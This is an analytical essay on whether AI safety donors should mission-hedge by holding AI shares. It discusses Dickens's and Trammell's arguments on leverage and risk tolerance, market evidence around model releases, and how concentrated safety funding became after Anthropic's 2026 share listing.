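Dickens considered mispricing perhaps the strongest reason to buy AI shares. If the hedge is weak (a progress volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.2), AI shares need to beat the stock market by only 1 percentage point a year to be a better buy than the market portfolio. To be a better buy than the factor portfolio, they need to beat the stock market by 10 points a year with the weak hedge and by 3 with a strong one. The rule gives about 6 points instead of 10, so the 10-point figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

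Even a small mispricing could therefore matter more than whether a donor hedges. But a donor who expects rapid AI progress won't necessarily profit from it. In the comments, Dickens pointed out that the gains would have to go to the companies the donor had picked, and that some investors were already extremely optimistic about AI. Fast-growing companies as a group have also tended to underperform the market, although the best performers are nearly always among them.

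Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission-hedge, and 60% confident that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. He was 90% confident that his fixed inputs, taken together, favoured hedging more than the true values would. He also gave a 10% chance that he had missed something critical in favour of hedging. Earlier, in an October 2021 comment on his own post about oil, he had been "still 50/50" on whether mission hedging was worthwhile at all.

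Dickens doesn't seem to have returned to the subject recently. None of the posts listed in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, between August and November 2026 has mission hedging in its title, though one from October discusses whether AI safety donors should give now or later.

### Evidence since 2022

AI shares have done well since Dickens wrote. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has outpaced the S&P 500 since 2015, and Andrew Chen notes in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) that the gap in valuations has widened since 2023 as generative AI improved. A donor who bought AI shares in August 2022 would probably be glad they did. But this is a single episode, and AI shares would also have done well if the market had underrated AI.

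A finer test is whether the shares rise when forecasts of AGI move closer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) offers the best evidence so far. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier around 17 of these dates and later around 13. If Nvidia shares were a good hedge, they should have done better around the 17. But around both groups of dates, Nvidia shares and the S&P 500 mostly moved no differently than around randomly chosen dates.

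This counts against hedging, though not decisively. Nvidia's share price swings so widely over the twelve weeks around each release that only a large effect would stand out. Investors may also have learned about a model's abilities earlier. Metaculus is also an imperfect measure of progress, because even the 13 disappointing releases seem to have been mildly good news on other questions about AI capabilities.

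Bonds responded more clearly. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around model releases, mainly those that brought AGI forecasts forward. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%. In the six weeks around each release, changes in ten-year yields had a rank correlation of 0.50 with changes in the forecast date. Over twelve weeks, the correlation was only 0.15.

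If this pattern lasted, the bonds in the global market portfolio would already provide some of the hedge, making that portfolio a stronger alternative to AI shares. But the pattern is a fragile basis for an investment. Economic theory suggests that yields should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for the fall without settling on one. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields rise after releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

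Andrew Chen raises a different problem. AI shares may be expensive because other people want the same hedge. In his model, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter, because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Households buy listed AI shares as partial insurance. With a 1% chance of such a leap in each period, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly twice that of other shares. A chance of extinction reduces this premium, because households would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

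The paper's numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't estimate its size, and AI agents wrote everything except the preface. Still, the mechanism undermines Dickens's assumption that AI shares earn the same as the rest of the stock market. If they earned 1 percentage point less, hedging would have to add 2.5 points instead of 1.3, and the correlation needed at 20% volatility would rise from 0.22 to 0.42. The lower return would also be a sign that investors expect AI shares to do well when AI leaps ahead, which is what a mission hedger wants.

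Donors now have purer hedges. In 2022 Dickens complained that AI was only a small part of what companies like Google did, but since November 2026 anyone can buy shares in Anthropic. A purer share could still fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that leading AI companies lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might be tolerable because safety funding would then be worth much less. That holds if AI progress has stalled, but Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case safety donors could lose their money while AI kept advancing.

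Dickens's assumption that donors own no AI hedge has probably held up worst. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes future safety funding as dependent on AI companies' stock market listings. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Dickens put the correlation between legacy assets and the hedge at 0.7. If it is now 0.9, hedging has to supply 3.1 points, which requires a correlation of 0.52 at 20% volatility, just above the limit he thought achievable.

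## Philip Trammell on mission hedging and philanthropic risk

Philip Trammell's *Against Much Financial Risk Tolerance* appeared on the EA Forum in 2023, after the collapse of FTX. Trammell asks how much financial risk donors should take and discusses mission hedging in only four short paragraphs near the end. His post is still relevant to Dickens's case against hedging, which relies on donors using leverage, because Trammell doubts that they should take nearly that much risk.

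When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2026, Trammell was head of economics at Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and a research scholar at Stanford.

### Two kinds of boom

Trammell uses AI risk as his example and gives an argument in each direction. Stock market booms may tend to come when AI capabilities are advancing especially quickly, and money for AI safety may be especially valuable then. Alternatively, AI may speed up economic growth, "instead of starting to cause mayhem", mainly in scenarios where people have it under control, which would make safety money less valuable in a boom. A donor who expects the first kind of boom should own more shares than usual, and one who expects the second should own fewer. Trammell refers readers to Roth Tran for the formal treatment and lists the argument among those that could point either way. "I haven't thought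 about it much", he writes, adding that he has no strong opinion about which kind of boom is more relevant to the most important areas of philanthropy.

Trammell discusses shares in general, whereas Dickens discusses AI shares. But AI shares would probably do well in both kinds of boom, so Trammell's doubt applies to them too.

One commenter replied that this uncertainty is a reason to act. If investors are neglecting the risks from AI, the commenter argued, prices could swing further in either direction than they expect. Donors should then hold more shares, which pay off in a boom, and also put options, which pay off when prices fall. The options would provide money in the mayhem scenario, when shares might be worth little. However, option sellers charge for the swings that investors expect, so the strategy is a bet on mispricing and will probably lose money if investors have judged the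 risk correctly. It also doesn't resolve Trammell's doubt about booms. If AI is booming and under control, the extra shares give donors more money when there is less left to fix, and they would have done better to buy only the options.

### Risks that donors share

Many people in EA have argued that donors should take much more risk than people saving for retirement. A person with a comfortable income gains little from doubling it, but a small donor who doubles a gift to a large charity does roughly twice as much good.

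Trammell thinks this overlooks what happens to everyone else's money. Suppose a billionaire's ideal portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the billionaire divides the money among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them choose that mix, the last one should too, rather than put everything in shares because their part of the fortune is small. Small donors to the same cause are in a similar position. When the market rises, the other donors also have more to give, so each extra dollar does less good.

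The argument depends on donors' fortunes rising and falling together. For global poverty, it also depends on the stock market tracking the wider economy. Dickens told Trammell of two analyses that found no correlation, or a negative one, between share prices and economic growth. Trammell called the size of this correlation a central question but left it unresolved. The argument is less doubtful for AI safety donors, since so much of their wealth comes from technology companies.

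Small donors can reasonably take risks that other donors don't share, such as the risk that a particular startup fails. But startups also tend to rise and fall with the market, often more than established companies do. Suppose a group of donors would ideally hold 60% shares and 40% bonds, and startups carry twice the market risk of ordinary shares. If startups make up 30% of the group's wealth, they already supply all the market risk the group wants, and the donors without startups should hold only bonds. If the group depends on just a few startups, those donors should also offset the risk of those startups by investing in industries that tend to do well when the startups do badly.

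Trammell partly blames this kind of exposure for EA's funding losses in 2022. That year, FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and Meta and Asana, two other companies behind EA fortunes, lost most of their value. Money in safe bonds would have kept its value and become more useful. Another commenter objected that US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% that year, so only short-term bonds or cash would have kept their value.

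Future donations add to the exposure. In 2020 Dickens compared a community of donors to a young worker, who can take more risk with savings because future wages are fairly steady. Trammell thinks future donations are much less reliable than wages, because causes go out of fashion and many new EA donors are technology founders. Donors who expect such money should keep more of their current savings in bonds.

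Trammell thinks the best argument for taking more risk is that donors can support a variety of causes. When they get richer, they can fund the next-best cause instead of giving more to the first. In one simple version of his model, this halves their relative risk aversion. The argument applies much less to a donor who will only fund AI safety, although even that donor can spread money across different kinds of safety work.

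Trammell's "central guess" is that EA donors should take about as much risk as other foundations that support many causes, which is only slightly more than individuals take. He says a typical large foundation holds roughly 70% in shares, 10% in cash and bonds, and 20% in alternative investments.

### The case against borrowing

The usual argument for leverage comes from a formula that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969:

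share of wealth in stocks = (return on stocks − return on bonds) ÷ (relative risk aversion × volatility²)

Trammell uses returns of 6% for stocks and 1% for bonds, with volatility of 14%. Under the formula, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should put 128% of their wealth in stocks, which requires borrowing. People are usually estimated to hold about 60%, which fits the formula only if their risk aversion is about 4.25. Yet the amount they save suggests a risk aversion only moderately above 1. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle.

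Trammell thinks the formula leaves out good reasons for caution, though one could instead conclude that most people invest too cautiously and donors should trust the formula. The formula assumes that share prices move fairly smoothly, but sudden crashes are much more common than equally large jumps upwards. It also leaves out the disruption of adjusting to having less. A charity that loses its funding has to move to a smaller office and lay off staff, some of whom will spend months finding other useful work. New causes that would benefit greatly from a little money may also keep appearing, so a donor may want to save a lot while being careful not to lose it.

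By Trammell's figures, a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds has a volatility of about 8.4%. Dickens compares AI shares with a portfolio leveraged to 30% volatility. Dickens reviewed Trammell's post before publication and agreed in the comments that it argues for taking less risk than EA writers tend to recommend.

If donors shouldn't use that much leverage, Dickens's main alternative to hedging looks weaker, but AI shares may still be a bad purchase. A donor who avoids borrowing out of caution should also avoid a volatile basket of AI shares. In the earlier comparison without leverage, hedging had to add 2.2 percentage points of return at a risk aversion of 2. At 4.25, the level that would explain why people hold 60% in stocks, it would have to add about 6.9 points. With a progress volatility of 20%, AI shares would add only 5 points even if they tracked AI progress perfectly, so the hedge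 looks bad for donors who share Trammell's caution.

### How quickly extra money loses its value

Peter Favaloro, who worked on related questions at Open Philanthropy, agreed with Trammell that simple models can't justify leverage. But he thought Trammell exaggerated how quickly extra donations become less useful. A malaria charity, for example, can spend its first million dollars in the region where it does the most good and then expand to slightly less promising ones, so it can absorb more money than any single region could. Open Philanthropy had estimated a relative risk aversion of about 0.38 for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At that level, a 10% increase in yearly spending makes the next dollar only 3.8% less useful.

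Trammell had already objected in his post that this estimate appears to measure what happens when GiveWell's donors spend more and nothing else changes. But donors tend to get richer when markets are up, and governments, other donors and poor households may then have more money too, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

Favaloro replied that aid budgets and subsistence farming don't depend much on the stock market from one year to the next. The link might matter over several decades, but a foundation that earns and spends 7% a year will have spent about three-quarters of today's assets within 20 years. Trammell accepted that variety within a cause was enough to change the conclusion on its own, and that a figure below 1 might be right for global poverty. But he thought there were also reasons for caution on the other side, including EA's unusual dependence on technology wealth.

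The 0.38 figure is about global health, so it says little about how quickly AI safety runs out of good uses for money.

### A model of existential risk

Trammell offers a simple model of spending to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's future:

probability of survival = 1 − b · pˣ

Here b is the risk with no spending, x is the amount spent, and p is the fraction of the risk that remains after each unit of spending. If p is 0.9, each unit removes a tenth of the remaining risk. This would happen if each unit bought another independent safeguard with a 10% chance of stopping the catastrophe.

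Differentiating with respect to x gives the value of a little more spending:

b · |ln p| · pˣ

This value falls at a proportional rate of |ln p| as x rises. Relative risk aversion is that rate multiplied by the amount spent:

relative risk aversion = x · |ln p|

With p at 0.9, risk aversion is 0.53 when donors spend 5 units and 2.1 when they spend 20. Trammell uses the model to show that risk aversion could be high or low. The model also implies that donors should become more cautious as their field grows. Under Merton's formula, a field that becomes four times richer should keep the same dollar amount in stocks, so the share of its money in stocks falls to a quarter of what it was.

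The model can also help with the question Trammell left open. The value of extra spending is proportional to b, so if fast AI progress doubles the initial risk and changes nothing else, each dollar does twice as much good. That matches the main assumption in Dickens's model. But fast progress might also make safety work less effective by raising p. The table shows how much good an extra dollar does when progress is fast, relative to a baseline of 1 when progress is slow and p is 0.9.

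| Effect of fast AI progress | 5 units spent | 20 units spent |
|---|---|---|
| b doubles | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p rises to 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| b doubles and p rises to 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| b doubles and p rises to 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

When donors have spent little, a higher p mainly means that the next dollar achieves less. If they have already spent a lot, it also means that their earlier spending removed less of the risk, so more risk remains for the next dollar to reduce. A donor who expects fast AI to make safety research nearly useless should therefore avoid the hedge in a poorly funded field but might still want it in a well-funded one.

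These figures assume that donors spend the same amount whether progress is fast or slow. Donors who own AI shares will probably have more to spend when progress is fast. If they start from 20 units, an increase of about a third is enough to cancel out a doubling of the risk. In Dickens's main model, with a risk aversion of 2, the increase would have to be 41%. On these assumptions, donors whose wealth would grow by more than that in an AI boom are already hedged more than they need to be.

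### Underpriced AI and patient donors

Trammell is more positive about betting that AI is underpriced than about hedging. He used to think that people who expected to beat the market were almost always wrong. By 2023 he thought EA donors might manage it "at least to a moderate extent", because their search for ways to do good had led them to study AI closely. He also thought AI had a good chance of dramatically speeding up economic growth, a view he considered rare among economists, and that this chance justified taking more risk than most people do.

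The bet was easier to defend when few investors were paying attention to AI. According to Canelakes's *Voluntary, revocable* (2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors may still underrate AI, but they are plainly paying attention to it now.

Trammell's later advice seems bolder, but it is for people who care about their share of the world's wealth rather than how much they can spend in absolute terms. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) imagine a future in which machines can do all human work and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. They tell readers who want their heirs or favourite causes to own a meaningful share of that future to get into private AI companies and "invest unusually risk-tolerantly", while warning that they "will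 probably go bust". A donor who wants to pay for safety research before transformative AI arrives needs a budget, so this advice doesn't overturn Trammell's earlier case for caution.

Trammell and Patel also mention a problem for hedgers. AI could increase dividends while share prices fall, for example because higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. That might not bother an investor who plans to live off the dividends, but it would hurt a mission hedger, who plans to sell the shares and spend the money quickly.

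Among EA donors, Trammell is also known for his work on patient philanthropy, the idea that donors who value future people as much as present ones may do more good by investing now and giving later. Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of the world's wealth after full automation. US foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets a year, and returns could be many times higher than that. Patient donors hold their money longer, so they have more reason to care how they invest it. But money for AI safety may have a deadline, because any savings left after transformative AI goes badly will probably be of little use.

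### Safety donors after Anthropic's flotation

Trammell's warning about donors who depend on a few startups applies even more strongly in 2026. For years the main funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, which began as the vehicle for giving by the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up with their Facebook fortune. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now also seeks money from other donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Much of the new money will come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, about a tenth of its value, but hasn't said how quickly it will spend it.

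Anthropic is the largest new source. Canelakes puts Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. About $74 billion of that is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. The other $70 billion or so is shares pledged by employees and the company's matching gifts. The total changes by about $1.6 billion for every dollar change in the share price, which moved by more than $30 within the first three days of trading. On the third day, the shares fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose by about 6%.

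The co-founders' pledges would add $112 billion at the offer price, but the co-founders can withdraw them and haven't decided who will receive the money.

Nobody yet knows how much of this will go to AI safety. James Pollard of the Associated Press reports that nonprofits hope to steer some of the employees' money towards causes from global health to animal welfare. But even 5% of the $144 billion would be more than $7 billion, and nearly all of it would depend on one company's share price.

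The Public Benefit Fund also has something like a mission hedge built in. Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. The board could next do this at about $124.50 a share. If it then added the full amount, the fund's holding would be worth roughly $150 billion, about twice its value on 23 November, though the share price would have risen only 42%. But the fund has no published timetable for spending the money, so it may not help with an urgent problem.

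Trammell's argument implies that a safety donor who owns no AI shares should now do the opposite of mission hedging and hold safe bonds, or shares in industries that do well when AI companies struggle, so that some safety money survives a crash. An ordinary index fund may be a poor choice, because it contains many technology companies. Anthropic's employees can't treat their shares as a small, private gamble, because they all hold shares in the same company.

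Some employees can't reduce this risk yet. Canelakes reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the co-founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Some employees also don't want to sell. When Anthropic let staff sell shares in April 2026, buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted.

Trammell's advice to offset other donors' risks also assumes those donors won't respond. If Anthropic's employees kept more of their shares because they expected others to hold bonds, the safety field as a whole would be no better protected.
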